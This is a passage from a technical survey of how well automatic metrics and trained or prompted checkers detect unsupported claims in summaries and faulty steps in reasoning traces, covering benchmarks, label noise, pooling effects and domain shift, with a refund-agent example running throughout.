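Averaging the scores of the three best metrics raised the AUC to 0.860, because the metrics made different mistakes. In 85% of the cases where the average was right and at least one metric was wrong, only one of the three was wrong. All three still missed some subtle errors. In one source, police question a French politician and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, but the summary refers to claims that she "worked illegally". Q² gave the summary a high score because most of the questions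 it generated had the same answer in both texts.

Earlier teams had disagreed about whether entailment or question-answering metrics were better. Fabbri and colleagues noted that those teams had used different baselines, split the text differently, and often tested on a single dataset. On a common benchmark of six summary datasets, the best entailment metric had a balanced accuracy of 75.7%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval, the strongest existing question-answering metric. Fabbri and colleagues' rebuilt question-answering metric, QAFactEval, reached 77.8%.

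The reversal depended on implementation details. When QAFactEval asked only about names instead of all noun phrases, its accuracy on the development data fell from 77.5% to 66.4%, since a summary had only about three names to ask about. A separate change, requiring answers to match exactly, lowered it to 68.4%. Either change lowered accuracy by several times the two points that separated the families, so the earlier studies had mostly been comparing particular implementations.

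Agreement with human labels depended just as much on the choice of data. DAE, an entailment metric, correlated with them at 0.63 on one set of news summaries and at −0.20 on another from the same annotation project. QAFactEval combined with SummaC reached 79.5%, but only after the team tuned the mixture separately on labelled examples from each dataset. Tuning it on all the datasets together brought no improvement, which suggests that the right mixture depends on the material.

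### The standing in November 2026

The main public comparison is now LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark from the team behind MiniCheck. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a source and a human label. Models are ranked by the unweighted average of their balanced accuracy on each dataset, so a dataset with 16,371 claims counts as much as one with 358. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, an early post by the benchmark's maintainers, ranks Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small trained checker, first. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports an average of 77.4% for that model.

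Nearly two years later, the best score was only about two points higher. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the standings as of 15 November 2026. Five "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of generating text, held the top places with averages between 78.5% and 79.5%. The GauntletScore product, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, combines two such models with a general-purpose language model and also reached 79.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5%. For Jev, one of the five, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives an interval of 77.6% to 79.6%. Both intervals are wider than the one-point spread among the top scores, so the order of those scores means very little.

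Scores also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The leading systems score around 90% on REVEAL, which consists of reasoning steps, but all of them score about 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions. A company whose documents resemble ExpertQA's would have a gate that isn't much more accurate than guessing.

Systems with similar averages can behave quite differently as gates. Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore with each of its three component models, using a sample of 2,992 claims:

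| Checker | Supported claims wrongly rejected | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 17.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Reader A (decision model) | 10.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B (decision model) | 11.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C (general language model) | 20.3% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

Readers A and C are within a point of each other on balanced accuracy, but C rejects almost twice as many supported claims as A, while A accepts about a third of the unsupported ones. Which reader is better depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed error, and balanced accuracy weights the two equally.

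Godbole and Jia found the same problem in older checkers. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo kept 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B did nearly the reverse, with the same balanced accuracy. On 5 of 14 datasets, the two agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. Swapping one for the other would therefore change which cases a gate blocks, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

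These two checkers were also not especially good at comparing text generators, which is what system-level tests are meant to assess. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs of generators, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%. In these cases, the checkers either missed a real difference or found one that the human labels did not support. Neither ever ranked a clearly worse generator above a better one.

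### How pooling flatters a detector

Some recent AUC figures look much better than these accuracies. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports 0.924 on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers and summaries that language models wrote from supplied documents. In its method, a second language model reads the documents, the question and the finished response, without generating anything. The method averages this model's internal activations over the words of the response, and a simple classifier turns the average into a probability that something in the response is unsupported. The best result came from averaging that probability with the score of LettuceDetect, a detector that marks unsupported passages.

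The AUC of 0.924 comes from pooling all 2,700 test responses, which cover three tasks and six generators. When Rathmayr and colleagues calculated the same detector's AUC for each task separately and averaged the results, it fell to 0.901. When they did this for each generator instead, the average was 0.896.

Pooling raises a detector's score because some generators make far more errors than others, and the detector gets credit for telling the generators apart. Suppose a test set has 100 traces from a careful agent, 10 of them faulty, and 100 from a careless agent, 50 of them faulty. A detector gives every trace from the careful agent the same high score and every trace from the careless agent the same low one. Within each agent's traces all scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5. The pooled set has 140 sound and 60 faulty traces, which make 8,400 pairs of one sound and one faulty trace. The sound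 trace scores higher in 90 × 50 = 4,500 pairs and lower in 50 × 10 = 500, and the other 3,400 are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUC is therefore (4,500 + 1,700) ÷ 8,400 = 0.74, although the detector cannot distinguish sound from faulty traces by the same agent. System-level correlation has the same flaw.

In RAGTruth, the share of responses with unsupported content ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The Grounding Probes method loses only about 0.03 when the generators are separated, so differences between generators explain little of its performance. MiniCheck does much worse on the same responses. Its AUC is 0.663 when the tasks are pooled, but between 0.490 and 0.605 on the separate tasks, and the lower figure is no better than guessing. The test may be unfair to MiniCheck, which was designed for single sentences and here had to judge whole responses. Even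 so, someone who saw only the pooled figure would think it had some ability on every task.

A shop with one refund agent should look at the results for a single generator, preferably one with a similar error rate. On the two generators with error rates of about 10%, the combined detector's F1 at a threshold of 0.5 dropped from 0.820 to between 0.563 and 0.579. F1 balances the share of flagged responses that contain errors against the share of errors caught. Part of the drop occurs because false alarms make up more of the flags when errors are rare. But the threshold was also poorly placed for those generators, and Rathmayr and colleagues advise setting a new one when the error rate differs from the dataset's.

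LLM-AggreFact averages results across its 11 datasets instead of pooling them. But most of those datasets mix output from several generators, which may still inflate the scores somewhat within each dataset.

### Errors in the labels

All of these results treat the human labels as correct, but *TRUE* gave early evidence that such labels can be wrong. Of 80 texts that all three of its best metrics had misjudged, 35 had the wrong label, as did 10 texts in a random sample of 100.

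Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic check in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They drew examples from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and first used a language model to discard statements that made no sense on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." That removed about 42% of the examples, and further filtering and balancing left 1,749.

Four language models then judged every example. Where a model disagreed with the human label, three more model-based checks assessed its reasoning, and two human annotators reviewed the examples that passed. Of these 344 cases, the annotators found that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong in the other 68. That makes 6.7% of all 1,749 examples mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to the original datasets, because they had filtered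 the data and not rechecked every example by hand.

The corrected examples form a benchmark called ClearFacts, and the ambiguous ones form a separate set, GrayFacts. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version ranked second of nine models on the uncorrected data, with a score of 73.4. On ClearFacts it scored 81.2 and fell to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 and took second place. A buyer who relied on the old labels would have preferred MiniCheck to o1, even though o1 was more accurate.

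The correction may favour large language models somewhat. People rechecked a label only if it differed from the answer of at least one of the four models, so a wrong label that matched all four answers would have gone unnoticed. The study excluded those four models from the ranking, but others like o1 may well make similar errors. The same selection helps explain the strange results on GrayFacts, where o1 scored 9.4 and the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, because these were examples on which a strong model's answer had already differed from the label.

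The "unsupported" labels were less reliable than the "supported" ones. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, 47 examples were labelled "unsupported" before the review and only 21 afterwards. AggreFact-CNN is also where GauntletScore has its largest lead in the 2026 standings, at 76.5% against 70.1% for the next best system. That test set has just 57 unsupported claims, of which GauntletScore caught 33. If its labels are as unreliable as those in the reviewed sample, the lead is weak evidence that GauntletScore checks claims better.

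Whether a label is correct also depends on what it is meant to measure. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines automatic labels that mark anything absent from a reference text as a hallucination. When the aim was to find false statements, these labels often flagged correct elaborations. Removing the elaborations from the answers cut the false positive rate from 52.9% to 23.2%.

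### The best score a metric could earn

Wrong and disputed labels limit the score that even a perfect checker could get. On the 1,749 examples before correction, it would be marked wrong on all 117 with the wrong label. If the labels on the 159 ambiguous examples were random, it would also be marked wrong on about 80 of those, for an accuracy of roughly 89%. The highest possible score on the full LLM-AggreFact is probably lower, since it still contains the kind of statement that the filter removed. That may be one reason why its top scores have barely moved since early 2025, and why every leading system scores near 60% on ExpertQA. In the review, the number of ExpertQA examples labelled "unsupported" fell from 50 to 29.

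Adding annotators reduces errors from carelessness. If each annotator misreads a clear case 10% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect checker can match a single annotator's labels 90% of the time, but it can match the majority of three about 97% of the time. Adding annotators helps much less when a case is ambiguous. If 60% of careful readers would accept a step and 40% would not, a majority of three will reject it about 35% of the time.

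Such disagreement is common. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 for its new benchmark, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Seo and colleagues gave each of their hard cases to two people, the pair agreed only 52.4% of the time at first.

A metric can agree with the labels better than people do without judging the texts better. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes an attempt to mark the unsupported passages in a competition's data by hand. The best annotator had an overlap of 0.48 with the official answers, while the team's best system reached 0.57. The team suspected that its annotators had lacked the original reference texts and had followed different guidelines. A system tuned to the official answers can learn such conventions without getting better at spotting errors.

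*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) suggests a way to measure the limit. The method is to split each text's annotators into two groups, estimate the best reachable score from one group's labels, and test the classifier on the other's. If the classifier appears to beat the ceiling, this is interpreted as a sign of a problem with the test, such as leaked labels, and not as superhuman performance. The study concerns emotions, but the same procedure could work for consistency labels in any dataset that keeps each annotator's vote.

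Noisy labels do limited harm to a screen, which only has to remove more bad traces than good ones. They are a much bigger obstacle to certification, because nobody can use labels with several errors in every hundred to show that at most one passing trace in a thousand is faulty. Some steps allow far better labels than others. Annotators can check on a calendar whether the gap in the refund trace is 28 days or 33. But careful annotators could still disagree about whether "the request qualifies" if the customer asked on the thirtieth day and the policy does not specify whether the day of delivery counts.

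## Do the metrics work on steps of reasoning as well as on summaries?

The metrics work fairly well for checking whether a reasoning step agrees with a source, but much less well for checking whether it follows from earlier steps. A summary only has to agree with the article, whereas a reasoning step may repeat the source, derive something new from it, or build on an earlier step that is itself wrong. Since 2022, some researchers have adapted the older metrics to reasoning traces, and others have trained models on labelled steps.

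### Metrics built from older parts

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a suite of 18 scores for reasoning traces, each running from 0 to 1. To measure alignment, an encoder turns every step and source sentence into a vector, and the program averages each step's similarity to its nearest source sentence. Repetition scores use similar vectors to find steps that paraphrase earlier ones. Fluency scores measure how predictable the wording is to GPT-2, an old language model, and whether the grammar is acceptable. None of these three kinds of score tests the logic of a step. For example, "That is 28 days" and "That is 33 days" would get almost the same scores because their wording is almost the same.

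The logical part of ROSCOE checks for contradictions. An NLI model estimates the probability $p(h_i, h_j)$ that step $h_i$ contradicts an earlier step $h_j$, and the score is $1 - \max_{j<i} p(h_i, h_j)$, so one contradictory pair is enough to give the whole trace a low score. A companion score compares each step with each source sentence. Checking for contradictions is a weaker test than checking for entailment, because a step that is unsupported but contradicts nothing still passes. Step 3 of the refund trace should pass too, because a gap of 28 days is compatible with a delivery on 3 March and with a request on 5 April, as long as the NLI model is never given both dates together.

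*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) added an entailment test. It splits each step into claims, treats one as the conclusion and the others as premises, and estimates whether the premises entail the conclusion. In "the gap is 28 days and the limit is 30, so the request qualifies", the first two claims are the premises. Between steps, ReCEval looks for contradictions instead, comparing each conclusion with earlier conclusions and source sentences one at a time.

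ReCEval also measures how much each step helps to predict the answer. If $a$ is the answer and $s_1, \dots, s_i$ are the steps so far, the gain from step $i$ is

$$\log p(a \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - \log p(a \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}),$$

where a language model supplies the probabilities. The answer here is the one the trace reached, right or wrong. "That is 28 days" would probably score well, since it makes "issue the refund" easier to predict. The measure is better at exposing padding, though good traces also contain steps with no gain. In one test, 72.7% of human-written traces had a positive gain at every step, compared with 35 to 39% of traces to which the team had added a useless step. A gate that required every step to help would have blocked more than a quarter of the good traces.

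ReCEval did very well on traces with inserted errors. Prasad and colleagues measured this with Somers' D, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. If a metric gives no tied scores, a D of 0 means that it ranks a better trace above a worse one half the time. ReCEval's D for made-up content in science explanations was 0.89, which corresponds to about 94%. But on a language model's answers to school mathematics problems, its D for human ratings of overall quality was only 0.36, or about 68%, and ROSCOE's best was 0.28. ReCEval's D for arithmetic errors was at most 0.32, and Prasad and colleagues suggest that a calculator would handle these better. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they reported the best of several variants for each type of error.

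*Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a recent successor, MarODE, which combines three scores. The first comes from simulated random walks between steps, guided by how similar the steps are, and is high if the walks tend to move from a step to its neighbour. The second penalizes redundancy and uses a differential equation to track whether the steps keep heading in one direction. The third uses an NLI model to compare each step with the evidence.

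MarODE's Somers' D against human judgements ranged from 0.17 to 0.34 on four datasets. ReCEval did slightly better on one of them and was close to zero on the rest. Even a metric with a D of 0.34 puts about a third of pairs in the wrong order. On the mathematics dataset, MarODE's random-walk score alone reached 0.181, compared with 0.186 for the full metric, even though it doesn't check any calculations. Orderly traces may be right more often than messy ones, but they can still be wrong, as the refund trace is.

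Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* that ROSCOE's scores were noisy and highly sensitive to how an explanation was written. They relied mainly on LLM judges instead.

### Matching facts and checking inferences

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) tested both skills on the same traces. Its dataset, REVEAL, has 1,002 answers from three language models to 704 questions. Some questions are about general knowledge or sport, and others ask for a rough estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week. The answers contain 3,360 steps, and the team collected five human annotations for each label.

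The annotators compared each step that stated a fact with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. For each step that drew an inference, they judged whether it followed from the question and the earlier steps, assuming any outside facts were true. One sample trace gives populations of 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, and concludes that Texas has more people. That inference counts as correct even though the Texas figure is wrong.

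Annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic. Jacovi and colleagues moved the 18% of answers that had a badly disputed step into a separate set, so the macro-F1 scores below come from the clearer cases.

| Checker | Supported by the evidence, or not | Supported, contradicted or neither | Logically correct, or not |
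|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model, 11 billion parameters | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2-L, prompted | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B, prompted | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 20B, prompted | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 for each label, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. At least four in five of the inferences were correct, so a checker that accepted all of them would score around 45. The NLI model was the best at judging support but scored barely above that baseline at judging logic. It leaned towards rejecting inferences, while the prompted models leaned towards accepting them.

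A likely reason is that most NLI training examples pair a short premise with a claim that either restates part of it or adds something, so a model can do well on them by treating new information as unsupported. But a useful inference also adds information, such as the number 33, which appears nowhere in the order record. To accept that number, a checker has to do the subtraction, or at least recognise that the premises make it possible. Jacovi and colleagues likewise conclude that training on simple factual claims does not generalize to complex logical structures.

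The LLM-AggreFact benchmark tests whether checkers can tell if a source supports a claim. The scores of around 90% for REVEAL in its standings are therefore little evidence of whether the same checkers can judge an inference.

All the prompted models in the table date from 2022 or 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current judges. The NLI model's weakness on logic will probably last longer, because classifiers of this kind still learn mainly from short factual pairs.

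Even where the NLI model did well, lack of support was a weak sign of error. Of 40 unsupported steps that the team examined by hand, 21 were true, and a gate that blocked every unsupported step would have blocked them too. Often the retrieved paragraph was relevant but left out some background knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's top league.

REVEAL also supports checking steps separately. PaLM 2-L's macro-F1 was 61.9 when it gave a single verdict on a whole trace and 76.4 when a program combined its verdicts on the individual steps. For GPT-3, the same change raised macro-F1 from 35.6 to 71.9.

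### Conclusions that need several premises

A step-by-step check still has to include enough context. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, You, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared several amounts of context while keeping the underlying model the same. They rebuilt the contradiction and entailment scores from ROSCOE and ReCEval with a prompted language model instead of the original NLI classifier. They ran each comparison on four datasets, with both GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Qwen3-4B. The table covers the two existing benchmarks among them: PRMBench, which contains mathematics solutions with inserted errors, and DeltaBench, which has very long traces. The figures are again macro-F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

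| What the model compares | PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step with everything before it | 0.596 | 0.641 | 0.699 | 0.506 |
| The whole trace at once | 0.643 | 0.675 | 0.381 | 0.494 |
| ROSCOE: pairs of steps | 0.489 | 0.446 | 0.571 | 0.522 |
| ROSCOE: each step with source sentences | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.453 | 0.457 |
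| ReCEval: claims within a step | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.416 | 0.528 |
| ReCEval: each conclusion with earlier ones | 0.465 | 0.433 | 0.483 | 0.505 |

On PRMBench, both judges that saw the preceding steps beat all four ROSCOE and ReCEval scores, whichever model did the judging. On DeltaBench with GPT-4o-mini, the judge that assessed one step at a time scored much higher than the other methods, but the judge that read the whole trace at once scored lowest. The whole-trace judge sometimes returned the wrong number of scores, and the length of the traces seems to have made it less accurate. The Qwen3-4B results on DeltaBench are all close to 0.5 and show little except that the model was too weak for the task. It often classified a claim as entailed whatever came before it.

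You et al. attribute the failures of ROSCOE and ReCEval to errors that can be detected only by considering several premises together. In the refund trace, the delivery date (A), the request date (B) and the claim that 28 days passed (C) cannot all be true, but A and C can both be true, and so can B and C. Even a perfect NLI model would therefore report no contradiction for either pair, and taking the maximum over pairs would miss the error at any threshold. A pairwise entailment test such as SummaC would make the opposite mistake and reject the correct figure of 33 days.

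Giving the checker all the earlier steps solves that problem, but the checker may then accept a step because it follows from an earlier mistake. Step 4, "28 is under 30, so the request qualifies", follows from step 3, so a checker that takes step 3 as true will accept it. On another of the four datasets, a set of synthetic traces where one error spreads to every later step, the judge given all the earlier steps fell to 0.491 with GPT-4o-mini. ARES, the method proposed by You et al., avoids this because it tends to drop doubtful steps from the premises.

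Datasets also label steps like step 4 differently. You et al. count it as unsound, REVEAL leaves a step's logic label undefined if the step follows an incorrect inference, and some mathematics datasets label only the first error in a trace. The same checker can therefore get quite different scores for the same verdicts. Whether the checker also flags step 4 matters little for a gate on the whole trace, as long as it catches step 3. But if the gate returns the trace for revision, flagging step 4 as well could lead the agent to fix the wrong sentence.

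### Models trained to score each step

A process reward model (PRM) is trained on labelled steps and doesn't need a separate entailment test. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number at the end of each step. Its input is the question and the trace so far, so it can use several premises at once. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a PRM from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that classifies a step as correct or incorrect, and trained the model to classify each step at the line break that follows it.

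Training labels come from two main sources. People can mark each step as right or wrong, as they did for PRM800K, a widely used collection of mathematics solutions, but this is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to have a language model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the known answer. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed, the step is labeled 0.75. This label measures the chance of success, which Lee and Hockenmaier class as utility, not whether the step is valid.

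A step's label can be a poor guide to whether the step is correct. If a trace miscounts the days but the request is within the limit either way, nearly every continuation will still reach the answer that the refund is due, so the wrong step will get a label close to 1. On a hard problem, a correct step could get a low label because the model usually fails from there. Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend on which model writes the continuations, so they may not suit steps from another model.

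ProcessBench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, tests whether a checker can find the first error in a mathematics solution or recognise that there is none. It has 3,400 solutions, labelled by hand by experts with doctoral-level training. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on faulty and sound solutions, so a checker cannot do well by accepting everything. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model (PRM) trained on estimates of whether each step can lead to the correct answer, scored 31.5. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5. Prompted general models did better, with 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

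Pseudo-labels are still a problem in 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low score on ProcessBench for a PRM trained on them. The paper's new training method beat an ordinary supervised PRM in the same set-up, but an older Qwen model trained on far more labelled steps had the best result overall.

### Right answers from wrong steps

ProcessBench is also the source of the 51.8% figure for invalid traces with correct answers. For Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, Zheng and colleagues selected 500 solutions with a correct final answer and 500 with an incorrect one. Annotators found an error in 259 of the 500 solutions with a correct answer. The figure is therefore a share of the correct-answer solutions, not of all solutions, and it is not the chance that a trace with an error reaches the right answer.

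The share was lower on easier problems: 32.2% on OlympiadBench, 18.8% on MATH (mostly school competition problems) and 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems). The solutions came from Qwen and Llama models of 2024, and stronger models presumably make fewer errors on the same questions. The team also discarded about 30% of solutions because the annotators could not agree. So 51.8% is not an estimate for a current model, but the rise with difficulty suggests that a correct answer is the weakest evidence of correct steps when the problem is near the limit of what the model can do.

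A refund decision has only two possible outcomes, so an agent can easily get it right by accident. If most requests are within the 30 days, an agent that counts badly will still be right most of the time. A shop that tested its gate by checking only whether the refund decisions were correct would record many bad traces as good ones.

### Does skill on one criterion predict skill on another?

Developers often use one model to score several criteria at once. To see whether this is reasonable, Lee and Hockenmaier used other teams' published results to check whether evaluators that did well on one criterion also did well on another.

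Groundedness and validity were only weakly related in the REVEAL comparison above, where the NLI model was strong at checking support but weak at checking logic. Validity and coherence were much more closely related. On PRMBench, evaluators that were good at spotting contradictory steps also tended to be good at spotting missing premises. That seems plausible, since a checker that works out what a step depends on can notice either problem.

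The relationship between validity and utility was of intermediate strength, with an R² of 0.69. The survey compared each evaluator's score on ProcessBench with how well it picked a correct answer from several attempts at a problem. PRMs trained on estimated success were noticeably worse at finding invalid steps than PRMs trained from the same base model on validity labels. A PRM trained only on examples where the two kinds of label agreed did well on both tests.

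These are correlations between evaluators, and they have the same weakness as the system-level correlations used for summaries. A large, capable model will probably beat a small one on every criterion, which creates a correlation even if its validity and coherence scores are barely related on any given step. High transfer is a reason to try one model for both criteria, but the model still needs to be tested on the second.

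### Harder mathematics and stronger checkers

ProcessBench is now too easy to distinguish between the best checkers, and its solutions come from fairly weak models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems ask for a proof, so a checker cannot just compare the final answer with one it has seen. Human experts labelled all 1,860 steps, counting a step as correct only if it was right, was properly justified and did not depend on an earlier mistake.

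Under these rules, a trace can have mostly good steps and still fail. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. A gate that averaged step scores would make many of the other 68 look better than they were.

GPT-5 was the best checker, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 83.4%, and the open model gpt-oss-120B 78.1%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest PRM on ProcessBench, scored 55.8%, not far above guessing. Its score for finding the first error fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on the new benchmark.

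The weaker language models failed mainly by accepting almost everything. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2% and a harmonic mean of 24.7, which together imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the faulty ones. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held in general. The human annotators marked this as an error, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open checker, accepted the step, which looks like normal mathematical writing.

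The checkers ranked roughly in order of how well they could solve such problems themselves. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high also increased its harmonic mean from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over many quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no gain. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so spending more time on each step helps more than repeated hurried readings. They also found that checking was usually easier than solving, so a checker may not have to be as capable as the model whose work it checks, though it must be able to follow the argument.

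GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and language models have become much better at mathematics since this test. A current model would probably score higher as a checker and should handle the refund dates correctly. The size of the improvement is less certain, because stronger models also write traces with subtler errors. In the same study, all three checkers found mistakes most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers.

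Prompted checkers are now also used in work on process reward models (PRMs). *PRISM* (2026) gives a language model the problem, the numbered steps and the proposed answer, and asks it to mark each step +1, 0 or −1. A correct but trivial step gets 0. A wrong step gets −1, as does any later step that depends on it. This last instruction addresses the problem of step 4, but it works only if the model correctly identifies which steps depend on which.

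### Traces that change course

Reasoning models often write something wrong, then notice and correct it. A refund agent might write, "That is 28 days. Wait, March has 31 days, so it is 33." The correction fixes the reasoning but creates an obvious contradiction between two steps. ROSCOE's contradiction score depends on the worst pair, so it could fall almost to zero. The original trace, which never corrected the error, has no such pair and would score much higher, so a gate on this score would block the corrected trace and pass the original.

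Other step scores have a related problem. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that an abandoned step will score low on validity and utility even if the model corrects it immediately. A gate that uses the lowest step score will then reject the whole trace. Averaging the scores makes this less likely, but only by reducing the weight of every low-scoring step, including errors the model never corrected. A better rule would ignore steps that the final answer does not rely on. To apply it, the checker would have to identify which statements the model had withdrawn, and the word "wait" is not a reliable signal, since a model can express doubt about a step and then use it anyway.

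One way around this is to control the form of the trace. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) first trains a model on artificial traces that follow a fixed pattern for the task, with particular claims in predictable places. A program can then find each claim by pattern matching and check it, without a judge to interpret free text. The paper's example is chess, but a refund agent could fill in a delivery date, a request date and a number of days for a program to check. The method suits tasks whose steps are known in advance, and it checks only the claims in the pattern.

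*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, similarly ranks a step that a program has checked by running it well above a step that a learned PRM has scored, and treats the PRM's score as a proxy. For step 3, the code would reject 28 and accept 33, whether or not the model had revised its answer along the way. A person or a judge model would still have to decide whether a damaged parcel counts as "delivered", because that can't be calculated.

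## What happens when the subject, the length or the wording changes?

Researchers test a metric on particular texts, but a gate soon has to score different ones. Changes in subject, length and wording matter most, and each tends to break a different part of the metric. A new subject affects both the classifier, which learned what support looks like from its training data, and the threshold, which somebody chose using older material. A longer source makes the evidence harder to find, and a metric that uses the wrong passage can give the wrong score however good its classifier is. Rewording can change the score even when the facts stay the same, because classifiers respond to phrasing as well as meaning.

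### New subject matter

NLI models trained on the standard datasets reach over 90% accuracy on general benchmarks, according to *Privacy Washing* (2026), a study of contradictions in privacy policies. But one such model scored 66.34% in a 2023 competition on entailment from statutes. The tasks differ in more than vocabulary, so legal language may not explain the whole drop. *Privacy Washing* uses NLI only to find possible contradictions, which other models then verify.

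Sometimes the text alone can't show whether a claim is true. *CaseFacts* (2026) reports that standard NLI models perform poorly on overruled precedents, where an old judgment may clearly support a claim that a later one has made false. A shop has the same problem if its records still include last year's policy, which had a 60-day limit. That document entails that a request on day 45 qualifies, so a metric that keeps the highest score over all sources will give the claim a high score.

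Contradiction scores are especially unreliable on unfamiliar material. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports that bart-large-mnli, a widely used NLI model, gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 to unrelated text as well as to real contradictions. The paper's system therefore ignores raw contradiction scores and counts only entailment. A gate that used ROSCOE's contradiction check with such a model might block a sound refund trace because one step mentions the delivery date and another mentions the customer's payment card.

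Prompted language models can also have trouble with contradictions. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested RefChecker, a tool that splits an answer into claims and labels each one, with GPT-4 as the underlying model. The answers concerned the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code, and a legal expert labelled 838 claims. RefChecker split the answers into claims with about 98% accuracy. For claims that the law supported, its F1 was 78.6 on the regulation and 85.7 on the civil code, but for contradicted claims it was only 4.4 and 28.1.

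On the regulation, RefChecker caught one of the seven contradictions and wrongly flagged almost 40 other claims. A test with seven contradictions, one expert and a 2023 model is too small to give a reliable rate. But a gate is largely meant to catch rare errors like these, and a high average score over all claims would have hidden the failure.

### A medical test without clues from style

A detector can also do well in a new field by recognising machine-written prose instead of false claims. This could happen with several medical datasets in which people wrote the true answers and language models wrote the false ones. To remove this clue, *MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite the true answers and then make a near-copy of each with one small factual change. One pair differs only in whether mortality rose in patients "with" or "without" head injuries.

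The change showed how much earlier detectors had relied on style. A classifier using only surface features separated true answers from false ones with 80 to 88% accuracy on the older material, but only 31 to 56% on the 646 new pairs. An off-the-shelf NLI model reached a macro-F1 of only 56.6, even with the correct supporting passage. Three annotators with biomedical training scored 53.3 by majority vote when they saw a retrieved extract, so the task is hard for people too.

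The detector's performance depended most on whether it had the right evidence. Kwok and colleagues report that a strong language model scored 91% with the correct passage and about 35% with a wrong one, which was worse than with no passage. The test was harsh because the team kept only errors that a language-model judge had already missed. Annotators also confirmed only 85.8% of a sample as genuine errors. But the gap between right and wrong passages is large, and it also appeared on an older medical dataset.

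To address this, the team abstained when the question and the passage had few words in common. With equal numbers of right and wrong passages, this raised macro-F1 on the remaining cases from 61 to 74. It worked because the wrong passages were easy to recognise, with an average similarity to the question of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the right ones. A refund agent is more likely to retrieve another order by the same customer, which would look relevant but have the wrong date.

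Thresholds are another weak point. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes a filter whose threshold was set on one collection of claims and then applied to another. With some entailment-based scorers, the output stayed about as accurate as before, but the filter had much less power, meaning that it discarded much more correct content.

### Longer sources

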